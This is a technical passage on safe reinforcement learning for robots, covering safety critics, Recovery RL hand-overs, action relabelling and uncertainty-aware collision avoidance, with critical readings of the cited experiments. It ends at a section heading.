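The action *a*′ in the recursion comes from the policy, so the risk in a given state depends on the policy. If the cart learns to steer better and hits the box in only 5% of cases when next to the box, the true risk one step earlier falls from 0.24 to 0.04, with γ = 1. A critic trained on the old policy still gives 0.24 and stops the cart unnecessarily. If the cart instead learns to drive faster and hits the box in 60% of cases, the true risk rises to 0.48, twice the old critic's estimate.

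A critic therefore has to be updated as the policy changes, and old recordings can make its estimates inaccurate. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a careful action can look dangerous in data from early training, because random and risky actions followed it. They train the critic mainly on recent episodes in which it was already filtering the robot's actions. When computing the targets, however, they sample *a*′ from the unfiltered policy, because the critic overestimates risk at first and would reject most safe actions. The estimate is therefore for a riskier policy than the one that controls the robot.

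A network that relies on recent data can forget what violations look like, because they disappear from that data as the robot improves. Lipton and colleagues found that standard agents kept returning to catastrophic states as long as they kept learning, so their method stores dangerous states separately and never discards them. Saunders and colleagues saw the same forgetting in Pong when they penalised violations without blocking them.

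The classifier in *Trial without Error* depends less on the policy because it evaluates only the immediate action. In Pong, the same classifier stopped every violation by several other agents, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But the rule in Pong was simply to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen.

### Why a learner finds the underestimates

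Even a critic that is right on average can approve many risky actions. Suppose the cart considers 100 actions, each with a true risk of 0.30, and the threshold is 0.20. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each action has a 2.3% chance of getting an estimate below the threshold, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 does. If the cart searches until an action passes, it will usually find one whose risk the critic has underestimated.

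Training for reward makes this worse because fast routes close to the box earn more, so the policy shifts towards those that the critic wrongly accepts. In Road Runner, some deaths remained because the agent found images that the classifier misjudged.

Underestimates of risk are also more likely to be corrected than overestimates. If the critic underestimates the risk of an action, the robot takes it, and the resulting violations eventually raise the estimate. If the critic overestimates the risk, the robot avoids the action and gathers no evidence that it is safe, so the error can last indefinitely.

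### Early safety critics, 2020 and 2021

With safety Q-functions, the robot learns in two phases. It first practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, and the critic learns from those failures. During this phase, the robot picks actions whose estimated probability of a violation is just below the threshold, to learn where the boundary lies. In the second phase it learns the real task, taking only actions below the threshold if it can find any.

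Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method in simulation, using state measurements rather than images, and counted failures during the second phase. In the lava task, the agent failed in about 1% of episodes. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell in about 5% of episodes while learning to walk at 0.4. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. A robot hand learning to turn a cube dropped it less often with this method than with any of the others, but turned it better with standard reinforcement learning.

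Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy in the second phase keeps its discounted risk below the threshold, under four assumptions. The critic must be exact. The first phase must have covered all the states and actions of the second. Every safe state must have an action that can lead to another safe state. Any step that can lead to a failure must have a probability of doing so above the threshold, which rules out small persistent risks like the 4.7% risk of falling. They say that they make these assumptions for the analysis but not in their experiments.

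Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, tried to counter underestimates by biasing the critic upwards. Their training objective adds a term to the usual squared error:

minimise α ( E_data[Q] − E_policy[Q] ) + ½ E_data[ (Q − y)² ]

The added term lowers the estimates for actions in the recorded data and raises them for actions that the current policy would choose. The constant α sets its strength. If the network could set every estimate independently, the solution for an action *a* would be

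Q(s, a) = y + α ( π(a) / β(a) − 1 )

where π(*a*) is the probability that the policy chooses the action in this state, and β(*a*) is the action's share of the recorded data for the state.

Suppose the cart's recordings contain equal numbers of fast and slow approaches to the box, but its current policy chooses the fast approach 80% of the time. With α = 0.5, the paper's setting, the estimate for the fast approach rises by 0.5 × (0.8/0.5 − 1) = 0.3, and the estimate for the slow approach falls by 0.3. The average estimate, weighted by how often the policy chooses each approach, rises by 0.18.

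The critic therefore tends to overestimate the risk of actions that the policy has recently become more likely to choose but has not tried much, where underestimates would do the most harm. This holds only on average, and the critic can still underestimate the risk of actions that the policy rarely chooses. The robot may take some of these actions anyway, because it samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

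Bharadhwaj and colleagues also derive a limit on the probability that an episode ends in failure after each update of the policy. With high probability,

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here χ is the failure rate the designer allows, ζ is the error in measuring the old policy's failure rate, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. The last term accounts for the change in the policy, where δ limits the size of the update and ε_C is the most that the new policy's choices could raise the risk in any state.

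This limit is too loose to be useful at the paper's settings. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and the paper's worst-case value of 2 for ε_C, the last term is about 2,800, although a probability cannot exceed 1. To bring the limit below χ, the critic would have to overestimate by at least 28 on average, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap Q at 1. As they acknowledge, the proof also leaves out the errors a neural network makes early in training, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

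The experiments used five simulated tasks, none with camera images: two navigation tasks with traps, two in which a robot arm pushes a block, and one in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. The method reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Even with a limit of zero, the robots failed quite often early in training.

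It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the upward bias. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for α and found almost the same performance, although the shift in the formula is proportional to α. The threshold may matter more. They set the threshold to (1 − γ) times the difference between χ and the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.0003. If the recent failure rate is above χ, the threshold is negative and no estimated probability can fall below it. The robot then takes the action with the lowest estimate, however high that estimate is.

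### Critics with a limited horizon

Two designs from 2026 replace the discount with a finite horizon. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) predicts whether a four-legged robot will stay on its feet for the next *H* time steps. The horizon is called "receding" because it moves forward with the robot. The method labels each recorded state by whether a fall followed within *H* steps, so the labels come from observed outcomes rather than another estimate. A state's weight drops by 5% for each step between it and the fall, because the link between the two becomes less certain. A second training term penalizes sudden drops in the estimate during safe stretches.

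Five networks learn the same prediction from different random starting points. The final estimate is the average of the most pessimistic 40% of their predictions, in effect two of the five. If an action would reduce the predicted safety too much, a filter changes it by the smallest amount that its formula allows. The filter makes a slightly smaller correction when the five predictions differ, which is less cautious, but averaging the pessimistic predictions makes the estimate more cautious.

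A longer horizon helped up to a point. Ju and colleagues recommend 25 steps, or half a second, although their list of settings gives 5. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which reduced the reward and sometimes the success rate. They trained the robot in simulation on flat ground, using state measurements. They tested it only after training, on flat and uneven ground with random pushes and disturbed actions. It completed more episodes than a robot with no safety filter or one whose filter had a one-step horizon.

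Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate the safety of whole manoeuvres. An option is a fixed routine, such as driving to the next intersection on the left, that runs until it meets its own stopping condition. The critic estimates the probability that the option finishes without a violation. If *p* is the probability that the present step is safe and β(*s*′) is the probability that the option stops in the next state, then

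P(safe | s, o) = E[ p ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) P(safe | s′, o) ) ]

With risk Q = 1 − P(safe) and *c* = 1 − *p*, this becomes the recursion for the safety critic, except that the probability of the option continuing replaces γ. No discount is needed because every option stops within a limited number of steps. If the safety of each step is independent of the others once the path is known, as Ascari and colleagues assume, Q is the true probability of a violation during the option. For example, an option with five steps that are each 98% safe has about a 90% chance of staying safe, so its risk is about 10%.

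The estimate depends on the routine within the option but not on the policy that chooses between options. This avoids much of the problem of outdated estimates, because data collected under one such policy remain valid when the policy changes, as long as the routines stay the same. The drawback is that the critic does not account for anything after the option stops, so it gives a good score to a manoeuvre that ends safely in a place with no safe way out.

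The experiments used two simulated city grid maps. The agent observed its two coordinates and whether it was school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The safety rules were written by hand, and error-free sensors reported the four neighbouring squares. On the larger map, a critic trained together with the policy reduced violations during training by 83% compared with the safer of the two baselines that solved the task. On the smaller map, the agent sometimes had to repeat its previous action, as if it could not brake in time. There, the same kind of critic reduced these violations by 75% compared with a filter that checks one step at a time. A critic trained on experience gathered beforehand in a separate phase reduced them by 98% compared with the same filter.

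### Does an estimate of 20% mean 20%?

An estimator is calibrated if violations follow in about 20% of the cases where it estimates a 20% probability, and likewise for other values. Even an exact discounted critic is not calibrated, because Q is lower than the probability of a violation. To test a discounted critic, a researcher can instead record γ^τ after each action and check whether its average matches the critic's estimates.

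Some training methods distort the estimates by design. Lipton and colleagues draw half of their training examples from dangerous states and half from safe ones. A state with average risk then gets an estimate of 50%, however small the average risk is. If 1% of states are dangerous, balancing the data multiplies the odds of danger by 99. The odds for a state with a true risk of 10% rise from 1:9 to 11:1, which gives an estimate of 92%. Ju and colleagues draw 80% of their examples from unsafe experience, which pushes estimates even higher, although giving less weight to early warning signs partly offsets this.

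Such a distortion does no harm if it leaves the order of the estimates unchanged and the designer sets the threshold by trial and error. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold so strict that it blocks many harmless actions, then relaxing it until the agent can learn the game. The distortion matters if the designer reads the threshold as a probability, for instance to meet the limit δ on violations per episode. It also matters if its size varies between actions, as with the upward bias in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, because it can then change which of two actions looks safer.

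Ju and colleagues tested their predictions against falls that actually happened, which is close to a calibration test but checks only yes-or-no predictions. They compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots, while pushing the simulated robot at random:

| Measure | New critic, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, flat | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
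| Accuracy | 62% | 58% | 62% | 55% |
| Falls missed | 8% | 18% | 17% | 25% |
| False alarms | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Steps between warning and fall | 30 | 25 | 12 | 17 |

The new critic missed fewer falls and gave earlier warnings, but it raised more false alarms. The paper lists missed falls as "false positives" because "positive" there means safe. The reported accuracy is inconsistent with the error rates. If the critic misses 8% of falls and raises false alarms in 7% of safe episodes, its accuracy should be above 90%, so the paper must have measured accuracy in some other way. On flat ground, the critic was also more cautious than its training labels. Its average warning came earlier than the recommended horizon of 25 steps, at a point where the robot would still have been labelled safe.

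Calibration tests, like the thresholds in the maze experiment, need many violations, especially for small risks. If a cart takes 100 actions with an estimated risk of 5% each, it should collide about 5 times, but anywhere from 1 to 9 collisions would be unsurprising. Telling a true risk of 5% from one of 7% would take far more collisions.

All four critics learned from state measurements, so their results do not show how well such estimates work with images. When a critic receives an image instead of the state, the best it can learn is the average risk over all the states that produce that image. Suppose half of all bottles are full, and a movement spills rice from 90% of full bottles and from no empty ones. A critic that cannot see inside the bottles estimates the risk at 45% every time. This estimate is perfectly calibrated over all bottles, but far too low for the full ones and far too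 high for the empty ones. Averaging over the most pessimistic of several networks would not help much, because they all receive the same image and can all give the same 45% estimate.

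## Vetoing risky actions and handing over to a recovery policy

The designer can use a risk estimate as a penalty during training, so that the policy learns to avoid risky actions. Alternatively, the robot can use the estimate to check each action just before executing it, and either reject the risky ones or hand control to a recovery policy, a second policy that tries only to lower the risk. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2020) hands over control in this way, and several systems from 2024 to 2026 build on it.

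### Penalties and vetoes

A penalty changes the training objective, so that the algorithm minimises

L(π) + λ ( E[Q(s, a)] − ε )

L(π) is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the policy earns more reward. Q is the safety critic's estimate, ε is the risk threshold, and λ is the weight on safety. The designer either fixes λ or lets the algorithm learn it. A learned λ rises while the average estimate is above ε and falls while it is below.

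One policy then has to learn both aims, and it can do badly at both. Suppose the cart has never reached the door. Every attempt has earned about the same reward, so the cart cannot learn from the reward which way to go, but it can learn from the penalty to stay away from the box. With a large λ, the cart learns to stand still, while a small λ may let it find the door, but only after many collisions. A learned λ can rise after risky attempts until the cart stops moving, then fall until the cart takes risks again.

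The right weight also differs widely between tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the starting value of a learned weight for each task, and the best values ranged from 10 in a simulated maze to 5,000 in another navigation task. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that all started from the same pretrained policy. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push a puck without leaving a boundary. Three methods that train one policy on reward and safety together ended with average total rewards between 95 and 421, while a method with a separate recovery policy reached 4,594. These figures do not count failures.

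With a veto, the same policy keeps proposing actions until the critic's risk estimate for one of them is below the threshold. The safety Q-functions of Srinivasan and colleagues work this way. A veto helps only if the policy sometimes proposes something safe. If the cart is speeding towards the box and its policy brakes with a probability of 0.1%, the chance that 100 proposals include braking is only about 10%. Training for reward can make braking even rarer. A recovery policy would brake immediately, because it is trained only to keep estimated risk low.

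### How Recovery RL works

Before the robot starts learning its task, it needs offline data that include violations but need not show anyone completing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues use these data to train a safety critic, with the recursion described earlier, and a recovery policy that chooses actions with low estimated risk.

The robot then begins its task with a third network, the task policy, which learns from reward alone. At every step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. If the estimate is at or below the threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the recovery policy takes over until the task policy proposes an action that passes this test. After each step, the robot stores the reward for training the task policy and the violation indicator for training the critic and recovery policy. All three networks usually continue to learn during the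 task.

The recovery policy comes in two versions. The model-free version is a network that maps an observation directly to an action and is trained to lower the critic's estimate. The model-based version learns a model that predicts the results of actions. It simulates several hundred action sequences in this model, adds up the critic's estimates along each one, and executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total. When the observations are camera images, the model predicts latent states.

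The critic learns from what the robot actually does, so its risk estimates include the effect of future hand-overs. Suppose the cart approaches the box at a speed at which the task policy alone would hit it 60% of the time, but the recovery policy would brake successfully 95% of the time. Ignoring the discount, the estimated risk is about 5%. With a threshold of 10%, the cart may drive up to the box and hand over control later. If the critic assumed no hand-overs, its estimate would be 60%, and the approach would be vetoed even though it is mostly harmless. However, the low estimate is correct only while the recovery policy brakes this reliably. If the floor is wet and braking fails half the time, the true risk is 50%, but the estimate stays at 5% until the critic has learned from enough collisions.

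### Recording the proposed action

After a hand-over, the robot executes a different action from the one the task policy proposed. Whether the task policy learns anything can depend on which of the two actions the robot records.

Suppose the cart is in front of the box and can drive straight or steer left. Each step gives a reward of −1. Steering left gets the cart to the door in 10 steps, so the value of this action, the total reward that follows it, is −10. Elsewhere in the corridor, driving straight has always been faster, so the network estimates its value at −6 here too. The task policy therefore proposes driving straight. The estimated risk is too high, so the recovery policy brakes and the cart stays where it is.

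If the robot records that it braked, its data contain nothing to correct the value of −6 for driving straight, so it proposes driving straight at every later step. If it records driving straight instead, it learns that this action loses 1 point and leaves the cart in the same place. The value of driving straight is then −1 plus the best value available from that place, which gives −7 after the first update, then −8, −9, −10 and −11. Steering left now looks better, so the cart drives around the box.

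This substitution is called relabelling. Thananjeyan and colleagues justify it by treating the critic and the recovery policy as part of the task policy's environment. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, the task policy learns in an environment with

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and P(s′ | s, a_rec) otherwise

where *a*_rec is the recovery policy's action. The critic and the recovery policy still train on the executed action, because they have to learn what braking really does. Standard results about learning apply to the modified environment only if it stays the same, but it changes whenever the critic or the recovery policy changes.

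Relabelling can also make the task policy dependent on the hand-over. In the modified environment, every rejected action has the same result, so trying to ram the box is no worse than trying to nudge it. If braking hard is useful, the task policy can learn to drive at the box to trigger the braking. The robot would then be dangerous without its critic and recovery policy, even after training. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes how SAILR, a method from 2021, counters this by penalising each proposed action that has to be replaced.

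In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) accept relabelling for algorithms like the one in Recovery RL, which can learn from old data or from another policy's actions. They argue that it biases PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions that the current policy has just chosen. This seems too strong for their own setup, in which the recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves a predefined safe region. The task policy's proposed action then has no influence on what happens next, so its effect on the update averages out to zero, adding noise but not bias. Recording the recovery policy's action as if the task policy had chosen it does cause bias. They avoid both the noise and the bias by leaving the recovery steps out of the policy update, while still counting the rewards that follow.

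### The experiments of 2020

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with 10 training runs per method, and counted successes and violations during training. In three tasks, a point agent received its own coordinates as input and had to move past obstacles or through a maze. In two others, a robot arm had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, and in one of them, a second arm kept moving in and out of the way. Only the sixth task, Image Maze, used camera images. For this task, the methods with a safety critic were given 20,000 recorded steps beforehand, of which 3,466 contained violations.

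Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. Much of the gain came from fewer violations, since the other methods often completed the task about as often. With the moving arm, Recovery RL succeeded less often than the most successful alternative.

In the physical experiment, a da Vinci Research Kit surgical robot had to move the tip of its arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles, using overhead images of 48 by 64 pixels. The offline data contained 6,000 steps, 649 of them with violations. In three runs per method, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. But the experiment compared it only with a learned penalty and with no constraint, so it does not show whether a recovery policy is better than a veto.

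In the block-lifting task without the moving arm, performance was much worse without pretraining on the offline data, but only somewhat worse if the critic and the recovery policy stopped learning after pretraining. Without relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task, as the cart example would suggest. Only 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps contained violations, so at the same rate, the 1,000 steps that proved sufficient would have contained about 18.

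The model-free recovery policy did much worse than the model-based one in both block-lifting tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that errors in the critic affect the model-based version less. This is plausible, because a single underestimate can cause the model-free version to choose the wrong action, while the model-based version adds up estimates over several predicted steps.

Each method's settings were tuned separately for each task to maximize the ratio of successes to violations. On the block-lifting task, Recovery RL was less sensitive to its settings than the penalty methods were. Trying several settings on a physical robot means going through several rounds of violations.

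### When a hand-over does not prevent the violation

Recovery RL can fail because the critic misses the danger or because the recovery policy cannot avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred:

| Task | Input | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Coordinates | 83% | 86% |
| Block lifting | State measurements | 95% | 98% |
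| Block lifting with moving arm | State measurements | 55% | 27% |
| Image Maze | Images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | Images | 0% | Not tested |

In most of the simulated tasks, the critic had usually detected the danger, but handing over to the recovery policy did not help. These figures don't show whether the recovery policy was poor or the warning came too late for any policy to act on. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a person for help instead, which would also require an early enough warning.

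On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control at any of the violations, so the problem was the critic. With its discount of 0.55 and threshold of 0.05, an accurate critic would trigger a hand-over five steps before a certain collision. The critic must therefore have underestimated the risk, unless the collisions were unlikely slips of the arm, whose cables make it somewhat imprecise. Image inputs cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic detected most of the danger in Image Maze, where it had trained on more than five times as many violations.

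Some situations are hard to recover from even with an early warning. Daneshmand and colleagues simulated Ant, a four-legged robot with a relatively weak recovery policy, and 8.7% of its hand-overs ended in a fall. That was over 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah, a simpler robot that moves in only two dimensions. The robot also has to learn to need fewer hand-overs, so their method trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only on recoveries that succeeded.

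On Ant, this method reached the chosen reward level in all ten training runs, with 43 times fewer falls during training than ordinary PPO. None of the five comparison methods, including a version of Recovery RL adapted to PPO, reached that level in any run. All the runs were in simulation and used state measurements. The comparison also assumes that a recovery policy already exists, so it leaves out any falls while training one.

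A designer can avoid some of this uncertainty by programming the recovery behaviour. Malaniya and colleagues describe the Simplex architecture, which switches from an unverified controller to a certified backup when a monitor predicts a loss of safety. Their own method switches to a controller that is proven to reach a goal and stay there. That proof does not guarantee that the robot avoids collisions on the way, so the designer has to check that the proof covers the property the task requires.

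### Collecting the violations in simulation

Even with a good recovery policy, Recovery RL needs violations to learn from. Producing them in a simulator can spare the physical robot.

*SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) used Recovery RL's critic, threshold and recovery policy for a robot arm that feels its way through a maze, a task similar to laying cables inside a wall. A script produced simulated collisions for pretraining, and the arm then learned the task in the same simulator. The finished policy worked on a physical arm without further training, so all violations during learning were simulated. The arm had no camera. Its critic received only forces and torques, because it might have memorised the walls' locations if it had also received the arm's position.

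When a robot uses a camera, its simulated observations also have to resemble the real ones. In *SafeMimic*, Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) addressed this on a physical household robot with a depth camera. They converted its images into point clouds, sets of points on the visible surfaces, because these differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. They trained a separate critic for each kind of danger, such as collisions or excessive force, and used the highest of the critics' estimates. Each critic predicted only one action ahead.

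The robot learned tasks such as opening a drawer or putting food in an oven from a single video of a person, by trying variations of the person's movements. If it found no safe variation, it reversed its last action and tried something else. During exploration, 0.6% of its actions were unsafe according to a human observer, compared with 14.2% without the critics.

Reversing an action is simpler than learning a recovery policy, but while it works for opening a drawer, it doesn't work for dropping a bottle. The critics also raised false alarms. When the robot copied the person's movements directly, these alarms sometimes stopped it from completing steps it managed without the critics.

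### Learning on physical robots, 2026

Two systems from 2026 continue to learn on a physical robot. Both keep Recovery RL's hand-over but train the recovery policy on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot away from danger.

Li and colleagues replaced the safety critic with a world model that predicts whether the next few actions will cause a failure. When they put Recovery RL's critic back, failures rose by 14% to 92% across the four simulated tasks, although the smallest increase was well within the variation between runs. Replacing the recovery policy with planning in the world model also increased failures in every task. This seems to contradict the 2020 block-lifting results, where planning did better, but the model-free policy in 2020 had to learn recovery from the critic's estimates, while the 2026 version had 120 demonstrations to learn from.

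The full system still failed often in simulation, in between 879 and 3,393 episodes over a million training steps, depending on the task. Li and colleagues also trained a physical arm on three tasks, such as pushing a fragile object around a wall, for 50 episodes each. The system had 73.1% fewer failures than the same learning algorithm without protection. An object detector turned the camera images into estimated positions, so the policy did not learn directly from pixels. For each task, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes steering the robot to record demonstrations, including deliberate failures.

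Unlike Recovery RL, this system does not relabel actions, so its PPO update uses the recovery policy's action and introduces the bias discussed above. Li and colleagues argue that this bias is useful because it pushes the task policy towards safe actions. They prove that it improves learning if, among other conditions, safe actions lead to more reward on average than risky ones. The reward condition does not hold for the cart when the fastest route to the door passes close to the box.

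In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) gave the task policy images directly from two cameras, along with measurements of position, speed and force. The policy controlled a robot arm that had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a circuit board. For each method, they ran three three-hour training sessions on the physical robot, counted unsafe events throughout, and tested the final policy from each session in 50 attempts.

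Their critic estimates both the risk and its own epistemic uncertainty, and the recovery policy takes over if either is too high. The average results per session show how much the uncertainty estimate adds:

| Method | Unsafe events during training | Success of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery, conventional critic | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery, new critic, risk only | 32 | 66% |
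| Recovery, new critic, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

When only the estimated risk triggered a hand-over, the recovery policy did little better than a penalty, and the differences were within the variation between sessions. The advantage was much smaller than the threefold one over a learned penalty on the surgical robot in 2020, although the tasks and algorithms also differ. Most of the improvement came from handing over when the critic was uncertain. All three versions used the same recovery policy, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

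Setting the two thresholds still required failures. Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. The complete method avoided 41 unsafe events per session compared with no protection. That is fewer than the 50 failed attempts, but one set of thresholds can serve many sessions.

Early in training, the robot sometimes switched back and forth between the task and recovery policies because the task policy kept proposing actions that were vetoed. Shithil and Liu store the executed actions, so the task policy may have had the same problem as the cart that keeps trying to drive straight. They did not test whether relabelling would help. The robot switched less often as the task policy improved, possibly because it had 50 successful demonstrations to learn from.

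The critic was also less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. With the usual setup, it detected 82% of the attempts that became unsafe. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, it detected only 57%, even though it accounted for its own uncertainty.

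## Choosing a speed when the collision estimate is uncertain

A robot with an uncertain collision estimate can continue slowly instead of handing over control. A collision then does little damage and still provides an example to learn from. The idea goes back to *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017), which developed it for a drone and a model car with cameras. The method, which needs no recovery policy, estimates the probability of a collision and how uncertain that estimate is, and penalizes high speed where either is large.

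### Several networks instead of one

The method predicts the probability of a collision during the next *H* planned actions, where *H* is fixed. A network outputs a score *f*, and the logistic function L(*f*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)) converts it into this probability. To train the network, Kahn and colleagues split the robot's recordings into pieces of *H* steps and label each piece by whether it contains a collision.

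A single network's score doesn't indicate whether the network was trained on anything like the current image. Kahn and colleagues therefore use two techniques to produce many scores for the same image and actions, and measure uncertainty by the standard deviation of those scores.

Bootstrapping trains several networks, each on a different random sample of the data. If the robot has *N* recorded examples, each network gets *N* examples drawn at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times in a network's training set and about 37% do not appear at all. Each network also starts from different random weights.

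Dropout creates variation within one network by randomly switching off some of its units. Engineers commonly use it during training to stop a network from relying too heavily on particular units, and turn it off afterwards. Kahn and colleagues leave it on and run the same image through the network several times, with different units switched off each time. Their network has two layers of 40 units, so a dropout rate of 5% switches off two units per layer on average. Dropout takes less computation than training more networks, but it underestimates uncertainty.

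The simulated experiments used 50 bootstrapped networks and a dropout rate of 20%. The physical robots had to choose actions in real time, so they used only five networks, with a dropout rate of 5%.

### Why the spread indicates missing data

Suppose the cart has to pass the box on a wet patch of floor and skids into it half the time. If 50 out of 100 recordings of this show collisions, a resampled training set will typically contain between 45 and 55 collisions. The networks' estimates are then mostly between 45% and 55%, and their scores between −0.2 and 0.2. The estimates are close together even though nobody can predict whether the cart will skid. More recordings would bring them even closer together without making the outcome more predictable. This remaining unpredictability is called noise, or aleatoric uncertainty.

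If the cart has only four recordings, two of them with collisions, then on average one resampled set in eight contains only collisions or only safe passes, and the networks' scores can differ widely. More recordings would bring the scores closer together, so the spread indicates epistemic uncertainty.

The argument is weaker for a glass door that appears in none of the recordings, because no resampled training set will contain one either. The networks' scores may still differ, since they started from different random weights and no example has corrected their response to glass doors. But if they all respond to the door as they would to an empty corridor, they will make the same confident error. Kahn and colleagues claim only that bootstrapping is more likely than a single network to indicate high uncertainty in new surroundings.

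### From a spread to a speed

The cautious estimate raises the average score by a multiple of the spread before converting it into a probability:

risk = L( mean + λ × standard deviation )

The designer chooses λ to set how pessimistic the estimate is. With λ = 0, the robot ignores the uncertainty. If the scores are normally distributed, λ = 1 gives a score higher than about 84% of them, and λ = 2 gives one higher than about 98%.

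Kahn and colleagues add the spread before applying L because L shrinks the differences among very low scores and among very high ones. Suppose five networks give the glass door scores of −16.5, −13.5, −12, −10.5 and −7.5. The scores have a standard deviation of 3, but L turns them into probabilities that are all below 0.06%, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 percentage points. With λ = 4, adding the spread before applying L gives a risk of 50%, while adding it afterwards gives 0.1%. The order matters less when λ is small. With λ = 1, both methods give a risk below 0.04%, so the robot would drive at the door either way.

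The planner then chooses actions that minimise

cost = task cost + risk × *w* × *v*²

where *v* is the robot's speed and *w* is the weight on collisions. Doubling the speed quadruples the cost of a collision.

Suppose the average score is −3, λ is 1 and *w* is 4. The robot should travel at 1.6 m/s, and its task cost is |*v* − 1.6|. If the risk *r* stays fixed, the total cost is |*v* − 1.6| + 4*rv*². Below 1.6 m/s, increasing the speed lowers the task cost at a rate of 1 and raises the collision cost at a rate of 8*rv*. These rates are equal at *v* = 1/(8*r*). Above 1.6 m/s, both costs rise with speed, so the best speed is min(1.6, 1/(8*r*)).

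| Spread | Cautious risk estimate | Best speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 1.6 m/s |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.05 m/s |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.46 m/s |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 m/s |

The average score is the same in every row, so only the disagreement between the networks slows the robot down. The robot starts to slow when the spread exceeds about 0.53. Even at a risk of 1 it would move at 0.125 m/s, because at low speeds the squared term is small compared with the benefit of moving. This helps the robot learn, since a stationary robot collects no new examples.

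The calculation simplifies the paper's planner, where the network receives the planned actions, including their speed, so the estimated risk changes with them. The drone's planner compares 190 straight paths with different directions and speeds, executes the first step of the path with the best score, then repeats the comparison with the next image. The drone can therefore also respond to uncertainty by steering towards an area where the networks' estimates agree.

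### The experiments of 2017

Kahn and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone, a physical drone and a physical model car, all of which learned from camera images. The crash figures cover all of training.

The simulated drone had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 m/s. Each experiment had 20 rounds of 20 flights. Kahn and colleagues retrained the networks after every round and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Without the uncertainty term, the drone came close to the desired speed by the end of training but had high-speed crashes earlier. With larger values of λ, it crashed less often and at lower speeds, but it learned more slowly. At the largest values, it never reached the desired speed.

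This improvement could just mean that a slower drone crashes more gently. To check, Kahn and colleagues replaced the measured spread with a constant, which adds the same amount of caution everywhere. With constants of 0.1, 1 and 10, training was no safer and the drone flew worse. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone performed its task badly. Increasing the weight on collisions without using the spread didn't reduce crashes either. This would make sense if the network greatly underestimates the risk. If its estimate is 0.01%, multiplying the weight by ten only has the same effect as raising the estimate to 0.1%.

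These comparisons show that not all added caution works as well as the spread. They do not fully separate the effect of speed from that of steering, because a large constant also gives a clear path and a blocked one nearly the same estimated risk. With a constant of 10, a score of −3 becomes a risk of 99.9% and a score of 1 becomes 99.998%. A simple speed limit would have been a useful comparison, since it slows the drone without affecting how it chooses a direction.

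The physical drone had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 m/s, using greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training started with recordings of six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. Kahn and colleagues ran the whole training process five times with λ = 0 and five times with λ = 2. The drone had substantially fewer collisions with the uncertainty term (λ = 2), especially at high speed.

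To protect the drone, a pilot took over when a crash seemed imminent, and each intervention counted as a collision. The results therefore depend partly on the pilot's judgement. Pilots may intervene earlier when a drone is flying fast, which would raise the collision count for the less cautious setting.

The model car learned without demonstrations or a human to prevent its crashes. It received images of 32 by 18 pixels, had to drive at 1.2 m/s in any direction, and detected collisions with switches on its front. Each experiment took about 15 minutes of driving. With λ = 1, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than with λ = 0, and it drove about as fast. The final planner completed almost 70% of drives without a collision.

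Kahn and colleagues ran only two experiments per setting with the car, so the 13% reduction is weak evidence. If there were 50 fast crashes without the uncertainty term, a 13% reduction would mean six or seven fewer crashes, which could easily be due to chance. The physical drone provides stronger evidence, but only for a single stationary obstacle.

### A robot that stays too cautious

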